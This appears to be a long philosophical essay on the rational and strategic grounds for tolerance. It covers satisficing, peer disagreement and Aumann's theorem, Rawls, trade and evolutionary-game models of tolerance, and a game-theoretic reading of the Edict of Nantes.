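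This seller stops early, but she is still trying to do as well as she can. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, would call her a subtle kind of optimiser, because she stops when she calculates that she would lose more than she would gain by searching further. A satisficer stops because the offer is good enough, and he need not know the range of offers or what he would lose by waiting. Schmidtz gives the example of the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, so he bought it and stayed there.

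Schmidtz thinks satisficing is rational when it serves a larger aim. People want many things, and the time a man spends looking for the perfect house is time away from his children or his work. To make his life as a whole go as well as possible, he has to settle for less than the best in most parts of it. He could try to work out exactly when to stop looking, but that takes effort too, and for a small choice like which toothpaste to buy, it isn't worth the effort.

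### Wanting less than the best

The philosopher Michael Slote thought that satisficing needs no larger aim to justify it. *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (Slote 1985) describes a seller whose agent has received a firm bid at a price the seller thinks is good. The agent has told the buyer that the seller may be out of town for a few days, so they could safely wait to see whether a better bid arrives. The seller accepts at once. He is neither anxious nor too rich to care, and he agrees that more money would be better for him, but he is content with the price. Slote sees nothing irrational in this, or in a fairy-tale hero who is granted one wish and asks only for enough money to keep his family comfortable.

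Schmidtz objects that being good enough cannot be a reason to choose an option over a better one. If a seller has two satisfactory firm offers, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000, he cannot justify taking the smaller by saying it is satisfactory, because the larger is too. Schmidtz also suspects that Slote's first seller seems sensible only because turning down a good offer is risky in real life, even if the example stipulates otherwise.

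They are closer than this suggests. In his lectures, Slote accepts that a seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 may as well take the $90,000, since he doesn't have to strive for it. The remaining disagreement is about the wish. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth but no reason to choose it *over* great wealth. Slote replied that great wealth is far more than the hero needs, and that this gives someone like him a reason not to choose it. He pointed out that many people offered two free copies of the morning paper take only one, even if the second would be no trouble and nobody else would go without. Slote thought that if not needing something can be a reason here, it would be odd if it could only break ties.

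That last step is doubtful, because some reasons matter little except when the options are otherwise equal. A man may pick the nearer of two identical mugs, but he would not turn down a fortune because it was across the room. But Schmidtz allows that a person may simply prefer a moderate life, and in that case the hero's wish makes sense on Schmidtz's view too.

The difference matters more when circumstances change. If a website brought in offers at a cost of only 0.02 each, the calculating seller would hold out for 98, while Slote's seller would still take 80. The calculating seller's reason for stopping at 80 would have lapsed, as a reason for keeping a truce does when the balance of power shifts.

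### What stopping early leaves for others

Neither seller is thinking of anyone else, and Slote calls the moderate person's reasons self-regarding. The effects on other people vary. By accepting quickly, Slote's seller helps the first bidder but disappoints someone who would have bid more on Thursday.

Being content with enough helps others most when they want the same scarce thing. In the earlier example, ten people had twelve loaves and each needed one. If each were content with one, they would have two left over and would need no rule about sharing. If they had only six loaves, being content with one each would not help, because they would still be four short.

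A satisficer can also set a high standard for what is enough. Schmidtz's example is someone whose goal is to be a millionaire by thirty. A fishing captain who stops at a "satisfactory" catch may still empty the bay if his target is high enough. A person who saves effort in one part of life may also use it to compete harder in another, as Schmidtz's account practically recommends. Slote thought that generosity tends to come from being satisfied with what one has, which is plausible, but many contented people are stingy. Modest aims lead to restraint only if they are modest compared with what is available, and a satisficer may never check whether they are.

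### Two answers to one sum

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) uses a restaurant bill to introduce a different question, about modesty in one's own judgement. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and each feels confident. They have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is more tired than the other or has drunk more. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, meaning that they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

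Christensen thinks it obvious that each should lose confidence in her own answer, and that they should end up treating the two answers as about equally likely. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose each of them makes a mistake in one sum out of a hundred, independently of the other. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The chance that both are wrong is only 0.0001. Given that their answers differ, the chance that the first is right is therefore about

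$$\frac{0.0099}{0.0099+0.0099+0.0001} \approx 0.497$$

She was 99% sure before her friend spoke, and now she should be slightly less than 50% sure. If her friend made mistakes twice as often as she did, she could still be about 66% sure.

Other philosophers think a person may sometimes keep her view when someone disagrees. Thomas Kelly, whom Christensen quotes, asks why the disagreement itself shouldn't count against the friend. From the first diner's point of view, the answer is $43, so anyone who gets $45 has misjudged the evidence. Richard Foley argues similarly that when someone he knows little about disagrees with him, that person becomes unreliable from his point of view. One could also say that a diner who added correctly shouldn't abandon her answer because someone else made a mistake.

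Christensen replies that the disagreement is as much evidence of one's own mistake as of the other person's. If two watches of the same make show 4:10 and 4:20, the owner of the first has no reason to trust it more because it is on his wrist. Before doing the sum, both diners would have said that if they disagreed, each was equally likely to be wrong. They also knew that each would then find her own reasoning convincing, so when this happens, they learn nothing that favours one over the other. The point about the diner who added correctly may be true, but she can't use it as advice, since the one who added wrongly feels just as sure.

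Christensen's rule is to set aside the disputed reasoning when judging who is more likely to have made the mistake. The rule sometimes lets the first diner keep her answer, as when her friend says each share is $450, more than the whole bill. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and her friend evidently hasn't done it.

Christensen also rejects a more relaxed response, which he calls "live and let live". Suppose two doctors study the same patient. One thinks theory A is 65% likely and theory B 35%, and the other thinks the reverse. The first might say both opinions are perfectly reasonable and keep his own. But if theory A calls for an excruciating treatment, it seems wrong to prescribe it while admitting the evidence supports his colleague's opinion just as well. His argument is about what to believe, and it does not count against tolerance in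 conduct. A doctor who thinks his colleague is wrong may still let her treat her own patients as she sees fit.

The restaurant case is unusually clear because a calculator could settle it and the diners have a record of past results. In disputes about religion or politics, people often disagree about which answers were right in the past, so they can't easily find out who is reliable. Peter van Inwagen worried that if disagreement with equally qualified people ruled out firm belief, hardly anyone could hold a philosophical or political position. Christensen accepts that people should become much less confident in a great many of these cases, and regards this as good news because it gives them a chance to correct their mistakes.

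### Perfect reasoners who cannot agree to disagree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two ideal reasoners who have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either learns anything particular. Each then receives different information and revises the probability of some event. Aumann proved that if the revised probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both reasoners know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

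The proof starts from the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. The first person's information divides this set into groups, and his probability for the event is *q*₁ in every group, so the event's probability over the whole set must also be *q*₁. By the same reasoning about the second person, it must be *q*₂. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability over the set, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

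Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. An abstract example from Aumann can be restated with cards. Someone draws a card at random from four, numbered 1 to 4, and Ida and Karl each estimate the probability that it is either the 1 or the 4. Ida learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Karl learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ida's probability is 1/2 and Karl's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but Karl can't be sure that Ida knows his. As far as he knows, the card may be the 3, and then Ida couldn't tell whether his number was 1/3 or 1.

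If they tell each other their answers, they soon agree, even though neither reveals what they saw. Karl says "one third", which tells Ida that the card is not the 4. She still says "one half". If the card were the 3, she would now say zero, so Karl learns that it is the 1 or the 2 and changes his answer to one half.

Real people rarely meet the theorem's conditions. They may not start from the same prior. Aumann admitted that people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily" about probabilities, and that this might count against the assumption of a common prior. He added that they may suspect each other of systematic bias, even if not of simple arithmetic mistakes. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points to further assumptions in the proof, including that both people commonly know that each revises beliefs exactly as probability theory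 requires and that neither ever learns anything false. Weakening any one of these assumptions in a natural way allows people with the same prior to disagree.

Disagreements about facts persist, and so call for tolerance, partly because people reason imperfectly and can't be sure how others reason. Perfect reasoners with a shared prior might still want different things, but they would agree about what was likely to happen.

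### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

John Rawls thought that free people would keep disagreeing even if they all reasoned carefully and in good faith. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he attributed this to what he called the burdens of judgement. Evidence on hard questions is complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Moral and political concepts are vague at the edges, and how people apply them depends on their life experiences, which differ. There are often good reasons on both sides of a question, and no society has room for every value, so people have to choose among things worth having.

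If this is right, a person can reject someone else's religion without being stupid, selfish or dishonest. Rawls argued that reasonable people will therefore not use state power to suppress views that other reasonable people hold. If a believer insists that his faith should be law because it is true, he will seem to outsiders to be imposing only his own opinion, since others can say the same of their faiths.

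Rawls thought that a believer can remain certain of his faith, as long as he accepts that he cannot justify it to everyone who reasons well. This asks less of the believer than Christensen's argument does, but it relies on a moral premise that Christensen does not need, that people owe one another fair terms that others could accept. Someone who does not care about fairness could admit every burden of judgement and still persecute his neighbours. Some believers would also reject the burdens of judgement, because they think God has made the truth plain to anyone who looks honestly.

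### When doubt favours tolerance

Can doubt support tolerance without that moral premise? Suppose an official is deciding whether to ban a herbal remedy that she thinks is harmful. Let *p* be the probability that she is right. If the remedy is harmful, a ban prevents harm *H*. If it is harmless, the ban does harm *D* to the people it deprives. Enforcement costs *c* either way. If she cares only about these effects, she should ban the remedy only if

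$$pH > (1-p)D + c$$

Suppose *H* and *D* are both 10 and *c* is 2. If she is 80% sure that the remedy is harmful, the left side is 8 and the right side is 4, so she bans it. Then she meets an equally reliable colleague who puts the chance of harm at only 20%, and they both move to 50%. The left side is now 5 and the right side is 7, so she leaves the remedy alone. She can still disapprove of selling something with an even chance of being harmful, so leaving it alone counts as tolerance.

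Her loss of confidence has this effect only because of the size of the harms. If the ban would prevent a harm of 40, the left side would be 20 even at 50% confidence, and she should still ban the remedy. In general, she should ban it only if *p* is greater than (*D* + *c*)/(*H* + *D*).

| Harm prevented | Harm done | Enforcement cost | Ban only if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
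| 40 | 10 | 2 | 24% |
| 10 | 40 | 2 | 84% |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | Never |

People who believe a great deal is at stake can therefore admit serious doubts and still suppress what they object to. Religious coercion has often followed this reasoning, since someone who thinks heresy leads to hell needs only a small chance of being right to think suppression justified. One reply is that he should also doubt his estimate of the harm. Another is that he might be suppressing the true faith, which by his own standards would be just as terrible. If *H* and *D* are both 10,000, the threshold goes back up to about 50%.

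Doubting one's own judgement can also make a person less tolerant. An official who is only 45% sure that the remedy is harmful will leave it alone. If she then meets an equally reliable colleague who is 85% sure, they settle on the average, 65%, and she should ban it. Such doubt favours tolerance only in people who were already inclined to interfere.

The inequality also assumes that bans work. If a ban prevented only half the harm, the official who was 80% sure would just break even. She might overestimate the ban's effectiveness, for the same reasons she might be wrong about the remedy.

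### Tolerance without doubt

The French philosopher André Comte-Sponville made the stronger claim that tolerance makes sense only when knowledge is lacking. For example, he thought nobody would tolerate an accountant who refuses to correct a mistake in his sums, because the mistake is certain.

*Tolerance And Intellectual Humility* (2010) argues that he was wrong. If the accountant's mistake is trivial and correcting it would be expensive, his employer may sensibly put up with it. The inequality gives the same result, because it reduces to *H* > *c* when *p* is 1. Someone who is certain that a thing is harmful should still leave it alone if the burden of stopping it would be greater than the harm prevented.

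The paper gives other examples of people who hold back without doubting their own judgement. A father keeps quiet when his daughter's boyfriend is too familiar with him, to avoid embarrassing her. A fundraiser lets a wealthy donor's racist remark pass because the donation would do so much good. A public official who could silence unfair attacks on the government decides not to, out of respect for free speech. The inequality fits this last case badly because the official isn't adding up harms. She might hold back even if silencing her critics would do more good than harm. People who believe in rights like free speech have a reason for tolerance that doesn't depend on how sure they are.

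Tolerance requires an objection, so doubt can leave a person with nothing to tolerate. A woman who thinks a colleague was probably rude to her, but isn't sure enough to confront him, is tolerating him. If she reflects further and concludes that he wasn't rude, she is no longer tolerating him. Tolerance that comes from humility therefore requires some confidence in the objection, but not enough to justify acting on it.

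### Whether humble people keep their convictions

Another worry is that people who often doubt themselves will stop standing up for anything. Michael Hannon and Ian James Kidd examined this in *Is Intellectual Humility Compatible with Political Conviction?* (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, 2024). Psychologists have found that intellectually humble people, who recognise the limits of what they know, tend to be more respectful and tolerant of others and to think less badly of their political opponents. Most writers on the subject hold that such people can be as committed to their views as anyone else.

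Hannon and Kidd agree that humility and conviction can go together, but they see several ways humility may weaken conviction. Humble people are more willing to listen to opponents, and the political scientist Diana Mutz found that people whose acquaintances hold a wide range of political views take less part in politics. Humble people may also sympathise with opponents and drift towards their opinions. And if they judge evidence well, they will notice that most political questions are too complicated for an ordinary citizen to be sure about. In the United States, a voter's opinion on gun control helps predict her opinion on abortion, although neither follows from the other. This suggests that many people take their views from their side rather than working out each one for themselves.

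There are replies to each of these points. Mutz thought that people with mixed acquaintances avoid politics mainly to keep the peace with their friends. If so, they may believe as strongly as before and simply say less. A person can understand why an opponent is angry without thinking he is right. If someone was surer than the evidence allowed, losing some confidence is an improvement. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard adds that a humble person can stick to her opinion in a disagreement when she knows she has given the matter proper thought or has special expertise.

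One study found that humbler people held their political views as strongly as anyone else, but other studies found that people who were humble about politics were less certain or less committed. These findings are correlations, so they do not show that humility weakened anyone's convictions. People who never cared much about politics may find it easier to be humble about it.

Even justified doubt about one's own judgement can be a problem when only some people have it, because it gives only those people a reason to be tolerant. If humble citizens withdraw from politics, they leave the decisions to people who are sure of themselves. A man who doubts all his political opinions may also doubt that an unpopular minority should be left in peace, and do nothing when a confident majority tries to suppress it. He can avoid this if he has better grounds for his belief in tolerance than for his opinions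 on tariffs or taxes, because humility does not require him to doubt them all equally.

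## Tolerance as a way to gain trading partners

Someone who never doubts her own judgement may still have a reason to tolerate people she disapproves of, because she cannot make everything she needs. If she refuses to trade with them, she goes without what they could have supplied or pays more for it elsewhere.

### What an intolerant neighbour forgoes

Muldoon, Borgida and Cuffaro (2012) observed in *The conditions of tolerance* that philosophers had written a great deal about the value of toleration but little about why any individual would practise it. Their first model applies the economist David Ricardo's argument that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The gains come from comparative advantage, which a country has in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make it than its partner would.

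Two neighbours, Hanna and Josef, each spend 24 hours a week making bread and candles. Hanna needs one hour for a loaf and two for a candle. Josef is slower at both, needing six hours for a loaf and three for a candle. To make a candle, Hanna gives up two loaves, while Josef gives up only half a loaf. He should therefore make candles and sell some to her.

| | Hanna's loaves | Hanna's candles | Josef's loaves | Josef's candles |
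|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| They specialise | 16 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| They swap 3 loaves for 3 candles | 13 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Each ends up with one more loaf and one more candle a week than they could have made alone. Suppose that Hanna thinks Josef's church is wicked and won't deal with him. Each then loses a loaf and a candle, which would take Hanna three hours to make and Josef nine. Measured in hours of work, her intolerance hurts him three times as much as it hurts her, and he can't prevent that by being tolerant himself.

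Ricardo's argument gives even a very capable person a reason to trade with a less capable one, as long as they give up different amounts of one good to make another. If Josef needed three hours for a loaf and six for a candle, he would take three times as long as Hanna to make either. Each of them would then give up two loaves to make a candle, and neither would gain by trading.

### Why this proves too much

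In a model like this, becoming more tolerant can never make Hanna worse off, because it only adds possible partners, and she can turn down any offer she doesn't like. Muldoon and colleagues concluded that their model supports the claim that "we always have reasons to be as tolerant as possible".

Intolerance is common, but if nothing else mattered, it would always be a mistake, and self-interested people would seldom make it. The example leaves out several possible reasons for it. Hanna may find Josef so objectionable that an hour in his company is worse than three hours of work. Her own congregation may shun her for buying from him. He may sell her bad candles. And if a candle-maker in her own church offers the same price, she loses nothing by refusing Josef.

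The claim seems defensible, because someone can have a reason to be tolerant without having enough reason. Hanna's reason is worth three hours a week, and a stronger reason can outweigh it. But then the model doesn't predict when people will actually be tolerant. Muldoon and colleagues recognised this gap and built a more detailed model to look for the conditions under which people are better off being tolerant.

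### When dealing with outsiders pays

The second model in *Economic Interactions and Social Tolerance* (Cerqueti, Correani and Garofalo, 2013) is a computer simulation of many agents who deal with each other one to one. The agents' levels of tolerance limit which links they can form. These agents have reason to become more tolerant only if the population is diverse, they have some material interests, and each has only a few of the skills available in the society.

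The bread and candles example illustrates each condition. If everyone had the same skills, no one would gain from trade. A hermit who wants neither bread nor candles loses nothing by refusing to buy them. Someone who can do nearly everything for herself doesn't need many partners.

Similarly, large groups have less need of outside trading partners than small ones, which weakens the argument considerably. Suppose that one person in twenty can set a broken bone. A sect of ten people has a 60% chance of having no bone-setter, while for a congregation of a hundred the chance is below 1%. The sect's members therefore have a strong reason to trade with outsiders, and so to tolerate them, while the congregation's members have very little. Yet the congregation's tolerance matters more, because its members are much better placed to make life hard for the sect.

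According to Cerqueti and colleagues, Muldoon and colleagues also found that a uniformly intolerant society has trouble changing because nobody in it sets an example of tolerance.

Cerqueti and colleagues studied how the division of gains from trade affects tolerance. In their game, people from a richer and a poorer group meet at random, and a mixed pair trades only if both are tolerant. Anyone who deals with an outsider loses some of her payoff because her sense of identity weakens. She loses more because intolerant people disapprove, but this second loss disappears once everyone is tolerant. Whichever attitude brings the higher payoff in a group spreads within it.

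They found that tolerance can spread in both groups only if a mixed deal pays each side more than a deal within its own group. For example, suppose two rich partners produce 10 points together, two poor partners produce 4, and a mixed pair produces 9. Partners from the same group split equally, so rich partners get 5 each and poor partners get 2 each. If a mixed pair also splits equally, each gets 4.5, and the rich partner would rather deal with her own group. If the rich partner gets 6 and the poor partner 3, each gets one point more than in a deal within their own group.

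Even then, tolerance may spread only if enough people are tolerant at the start. If a tolerant person loses 2 points to disapproval when nobody else is tolerant, and the two groups start with equal shares of tolerant people, tolerance spreads only if that share is above about 71%. Below that, tolerant people lose more to disapproval than the extra point they gain, and tolerance dies out.

Cerqueti and colleagues conclude that a fair division of the gains can spread intolerance, and that cultural integration should come before economic integration. The first conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the psychological penalty for dealing with an outsider equals the whole payoff from an in-group deal. In their example, a rich person therefore needs more than 5 points before she will deal with a poor one. If the penalty were only 2 points, an equal split would leave both sides with a gain,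 at least where few people disapproved. Their more general point, that a joint gain makes a group tolerant only if that group gets enough of it, is more secure.

### Why tolerance can come in waves

People often use visible similarity to decide whom to trust. A study from 2000 found little cooperation between players of different races in trust games. Game theorists model this by giving each agent a tag, an observable trait such as an accent, a badge or a skin colour, and letting each agent's behaviour depend on the other's tag.

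In 2001, Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published the best-known model of this kind. As Bruner (2014) describes it in *Diversity, tolerance, and the social contract*, each agent has a tag, which is a number from 0 to 1, and a tolerance level. An agent helps another if their tags differ by less than the helper's tolerance level. Agents don't need to remember what others did before, so the model can apply to strangers.

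Helping lowers the helper's own payoff, as cooperating does in the prisoner's dilemma, so the cooperation is unstable. In a group of tolerant agents with similar tags, a newcomer who shares the tag but is less tolerant gets help from everyone while helping few others. He does better than the rest, so his kind spreads and the helping stops. A new cluster of helpers then forms around a different tag, until less tolerant agents exploit it too. *How fear of future outcomes affects social dynamics* (Podobnik, Jusup and colleagues, 2016) summarises the result as periods of high tolerance that give way to periods of low tolerance.

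Critics doubted that the model explained even this much cooperation. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod required agents with identical tags to help each other, however intolerant they were. Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt found little cooperation without such assumptions. David Hales found in 2005 that cooperation was very unlikely if tags changed no faster than strategies. In some models, tags change about a hundred times faster than strategies, so helpers can keep moving to a new tag before exploiters catch up. Bruner doubts that such cycles occur in nature.

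Specialised skills do not necessarily prevent the cycle. In *The Emergence of Symbiotic Groups Resulting From Skill-Differentiation and Tags*, Edmonds simulated agents with both specialised skills and tags. Agents with similar tags began to share what they produced, and more opportunities for sharing allowed the same resources to support a larger population. But the sharing groups then narrowed, and agents with one particular skill exploited them.

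### A circle that contracts and then expands

The waves depend on a temptation to take help without giving it. Bruner replaced the prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt, which has no such temptation. He set the payoffs at 3 points each for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag alone. An agent hunts stag with anyone whose trait differs from hers by less than her tolerance level, and hunts hare with everyone else.

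Each of 100 agents starts with a random trait and a random tolerance level. After ten hunts with random partners, she compares her score with that of one other agent. If the other did better, she copies both that agent's trait and tolerance level. (Tolerance levels are invisible, so Bruner assumes that people learn about them roughly from gossip. Small errors in copying them made no difference to his results.)

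At first, tolerance is risky. An agent gains by including people at a given distance only if more than two thirds of them include her, because a two-thirds chance of 3 points is worth the same as 2 points for certain. When tolerance levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this holds only for people within a third of the scale from her. If she includes people farther away, she hunts stag alone too often to gain from including them.

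Less tolerant agents who happen to have similar traits do better, and others copy them. The cluster of similar agents grows and its members become more successful, until everyone is in it. In all 1,000 of Bruner's simulations, everyone ended up hunting stag with everyone else. They had become so alike that they could do this even with low tolerance. Agents who always hunted hare made this outcome less likely. Universal cooperation emerged in 41% of simulations when these agents made up half of the starting population, and in 2% when they made up 80%.

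Once everyone in the cluster cooperates, tolerance becomes safer. An agent who becomes less tolerant refuses partners who would have hunted stag with her, while one who becomes slightly more tolerant loses nothing. Bruner started one population with identical traits and a tolerance level of 0.01, and gave each agent a 10% chance of a random change in tolerance. After 500 generations, the average tolerance level was 0.624. If traits can also change at random, agents with unusual traits find partners, and the population slowly becomes diverse again.

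Bruner compares this to the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle, in which people extend their moral concern from family and tribe towards all of humanity. Singer thought reason drove this expansion, but Bruner's agents need no moral reasoning because they only copy whoever is doing well. The economist Milton Friedman had argued that competition would drive out firms that discriminate for reasons unrelated to business. Friedman thought self-interest always favours tolerance, whereas in Bruner's model an agent may not benefit from becoming much more tolerant than her neighbours, because she will offer to cooperate with outsiders who refuse.

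### Traits that people cannot change

The first stage of Bruner's process requires people to become alike. People can easily change their clothes, but they change their accents slowly and cannot change their race. Bruner therefore varied the chance that an agent copying a more successful agent's tolerance level would also copy its trait. The table shows how often the circle contracted and then expanded when both traits and tolerance could also change at random.

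| Chance of adopting the trait | Simulations in which the circle contracted and expanded |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 59% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 30% | 91% |
| 40% | 100% |

If traits are hard to adopt, a cluster may break up before it attracts others. Even an established cluster is at risk, because random changes in traits leave many agents at its edge, where tolerant members are let down more often. This problem is smaller if such changes are rare. When traits changed a tenth as often as tolerance levels, nearly all the simulations ended in cooperation.

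With completely fixed traits, no random changes and no agents who always hunted hare, the population settled into partial cooperation. Agents became moderately tolerant and hunted stag with others fairly like themselves, but not with everyone. Many towns with several religions may look more like this than like universal cooperation or none.

These results are less encouraging for tolerance than the expanding circle suggests. People usually ask for tolerance of a religion they will not give up or a race they cannot change. If a minority gains partners by adopting the majority's faith, the majority has not tolerated the minority's faith, which may not return even if diversity later does. Bruner leaves open whether people would learn to ignore fixed traits and judge one another only by changeable ones. If they did, a shared trait such as style of dress might be enough for people of different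 races to cooperate.

### Insiders and newcomers

Podobnik and colleagues studied when a society could take in newcomers without tolerance collapsing. In their model, insiders give newcomers more than they get back, hoping that the extra labour will benefit everyone. This attracts more newcomers. An insider breaks off all her friendships with newcomers when their share of her friends exceeds her tolerance level. Other insiders stay friendly but may quietly support those who broke off. If the insiders who broke off and their quiet supporters together make up half of the whole population, all cooperation between insiders and newcomers ends.

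This collapse cannot happen until the newcomers' share of the population exceeds the insiders' average tolerance level. Suppose both are 40%. About half of the insiders, or 30% of the population, have then broken off relations. In the model, the share of quiet supporters among the remaining insiders equals the newcomers' share, which adds another 12% of the population. The total is 42%, still short of half.

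In simulations by Podobnik and colleagues, cooperation lasts and insiders remain the majority if newcomers assimilate quickly enough for the insiders' level of tolerance and the insiders gradually become less generous as the newcomers' share grows. Relations can collapse if insiders are too intolerant for the rate of assimilation. If insiders are too tolerant, newcomers become the majority, which the researchers consider bad for the insiders because their culture may disappear. Podobnik and colleagues did not test these conditions against the history of any country, and the half-the-population rule is an assumption. In their model, as in Bruner's, peace also depends partly on people becoming alike.

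### Dealing with people and tolerating them

Trade can explain why people deal with those they dislike, but dealing with someone is different from tolerating him, which so far has meant not interfering with him. Hanna might buy Josef's candles every week and vote to close his church, or refuse to buy from him and still defend his right to worship. Cerqueti and colleagues instead define tolerance as a willingness to engage with others whatever their beliefs, and Bruner's agents do not disapprove of each other's traits at all.

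Her interest in candles gives her a reason not to interfere with Josef only when she would lose the candles by interfering. So she has a good reason not to drive him out of the valley, but this gives her no reason to leave his church open if he will go on making candles after it closes. Her reason not to interfere is stronger if he can leave, or is likely to stop selling to people who mistreat him. This may be why traders who can easily move elsewhere sometimes get better treatment than farmers who can't.

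The comparison between trading and working alone also leaves out the possibility that one person could exploit the other. If Hanna could force Josef to accept one loaf instead of three for his three candles, she would have two more loaves than she gets by fair trade. He would be worse off than if he had worked alone, since a loaf takes him twice as long to make as a candle. Ricardo's argument shows that trading with Josef is better for Hanna than ignoring him, but not that it is better than exploiting him. It therefore gives the strong no reason for restraint unless something else makes exploitation harmful to them.

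Even without force, the gains from trade may go mostly to one side. Both neighbours benefit at any price between half a loaf and two loaves for a candle, but comparative advantage does not determine the price within that range. Muldoon later based a theory of the social contract on bargaining among people with different outlooks. According to Syndicate's *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, he compared the benefits of different perspectives to those of having neighbours with different professional skills. *Diversity, toleration and recent social contract theory* objects that people may reject his principle for sharing the benefits, because it is indeterminate or could lead to great inequality.

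The same critic thinks that Muldoon tends to reduce the benefits of cooperation to gains from trade. There are other benefits. A neighbour with nothing to sell may help to hold back a flood or keep watch for fires, which gives people a reason to stay on good terms with him, though that reason still depends on what he can contribute.

Someone who can contribute very little gets very little protection. Hanna saves one hour on every candle she buys for a loaf. If Josef worked ten times more slowly at both tasks, he could make less than one candle a week. Even if he sold all of it to her, she would save only 48 minutes, and a mild dislike of him could outweigh that. If he could make nothing, trade would give her no reason to deal with him, and he would be in the position of the creatures Hume describes as too weak to resist.

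Cohen, in *Defining Toleration*, requires a tolerant person to hold back "on principle", so he would not count Hanna as tolerant if she left Josef's church alone for the sake of his candles. Like the upstream farmer who sells her land, Hanna could suddenly lose her reason to hold back, in her case if another candle-maker moved into the valley. A new candle-maker would make no difference in what Scanlon, in *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, calls "pure cases of tolerance", where people still disagree but their respect for each other limits what they may do.

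## The Edict of Nantes: toleration between sides that cannot win

The Catholics and Protestants of sixteenth-century France had been fighting since 1560, and neither side had managed to win. That gave them a grimmer reason than trade to leave each other alone.

### What the king granted

King Henry IV had led the Huguenots, France's Calvinist Protestants, until he became a Catholic in 1593. He ended the wars with a compromise, the *Edict of Nantes* (1598). The *Edict of Nantes* allowed Huguenots to live anywhere in France and forbade anyone to make them act against their conscience in religion. They could hold services in towns where they had already established them, but not at court or within five leagues of Paris. Public offices, universities and hospitals were also opened to them. In exchange, they had to pay tithes to Catholic priests and keep Catholic feast days, when they could not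 do work that passers-by might hear, such as a cobbler's hammering, even at home.

Secret articles let the Huguenots keep armed garrisons in key cities at the Crown's expense, and special courts heard their disputes with Catholics. According to *Establishing Toleration* (Dees, 1999), these arrangements created a state within a state in the parts of southern and western France that the Huguenots controlled.

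Henry ordered both sides to forget the wars and made it an offence to reproach a neighbour over them. He called the edict "perpetual and irrevocable", but he also wrote that God had not *yet* allowed all his subjects to worship in one form. He seems to have hoped for a single church eventually, and he urged Protestant nobles to convert to Catholicism, as he had.

People at the time often called the edict the Peace of Nantes. *Migratory flows (16th–19th century)*, a university course page, treats it as a religious peace rather than an edict of toleration, because it aimed at a workable balance between two parties rather than equal treatment. The edict still produced tolerance in the sense used so far, which leaves motives aside. Each side thought the other dangerously wrong and could have done it great harm, but for some years most people on both sides held back.

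### A peace that depended on Henry

The two sides never trusted each other, but they more or less trusted Henry, the Huguenots because he had been their leader and the Catholics because he had converted. While they trusted him, he could punish whoever broke the peace first.

Dees models this as a game in which each side can accept toleration as good in itself, keep it only as a truce (a modus vivendi), or fight. He ranks the nine possible outcomes for each side from 1, the best, to 9, the worst. The Catholics' rank comes first.

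| France in 1600 | Huguenots accept | Huguenots keep a truce | Huguenots fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catholics accept** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 6, 9 |
| **Catholics keep a truce** | 1, 4 | **2, 2** | 5, 8 |
| **Catholics fight** | 9, 5 | 8, 6 | 7, 7 |

If the Huguenots keep the truce, the Catholics get their second-best outcome by keeping it too, their fourth-best by accepting toleration as good, and their eighth-best by fighting, because Henry would punish them. The same ranking holds for the Huguenots if the Catholics keep the truce. Neither side gains by changing its choice alone, so the truce is an equilibrium.

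The ranks are Dees's reading of the history, and treating each religion as a single player hides many quarrels within each one. He also admits that nobody can choose to regard toleration as good the way a player chooses a move. But people who see that an attitude would serve their interests can try to cultivate it, much as Gauthier thought people could become constrained maximisers.

### How fear brought the war back

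A Catholic fanatic assassinated Henry in 1610. His widow, Marie de Médici, who was a firm Catholic, governed for their young son Louis XIII. When the duc de Sully, the most important Protestant at court, left the government, the Huguenots began to believe that the Crown would no longer punish Catholics who attacked them. They thought the game now looked like this:

| France in 1615 | Huguenots accept | Huguenots keep a truce | Huguenots fight |
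|---|---|---|---|
| **Catholics accept** | 3, 4 | 6, 2 | 9, 7 |
| **Catholics keep a truce** | 2, 3 | 5, 1 | 8, 6 |
| **Catholics fight** | 1, 9 | 4, 8 | **7, 5** |

The Catholics now do best by fighting, whatever the Huguenots do. If the Catholics fight (the bottom row), the Huguenots get their worst outcome by accepting toleration, their second-worst by keeping the truce, and their fifth-ranked by fighting. The Huguenots therefore have reason to fight too, even though the truce is their first choice. War is the only equilibrium, and it is worse for both sides than the truce, which ranks fifth for the Catholics.

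How likely an attack had to seem before it made sense to strike first depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their ranks. Suppose the truce is worth 3 points to the Huguenots, a war they are ready for is worth 1, and a surprise attack leaves them with nothing. If *q* is the chance of an attack, keeping the truce is worth 3(1 − *q*), so they should fight only if *q* is above two thirds. If a surprise attack would instead be a disaster worth −9, keeping the truce is worth 3 − 12*q*, and they should fight if *q* is above one sixth. People who could not survive a surprise attack may therefore reasonably start a war even when they think an attack is unlikely.

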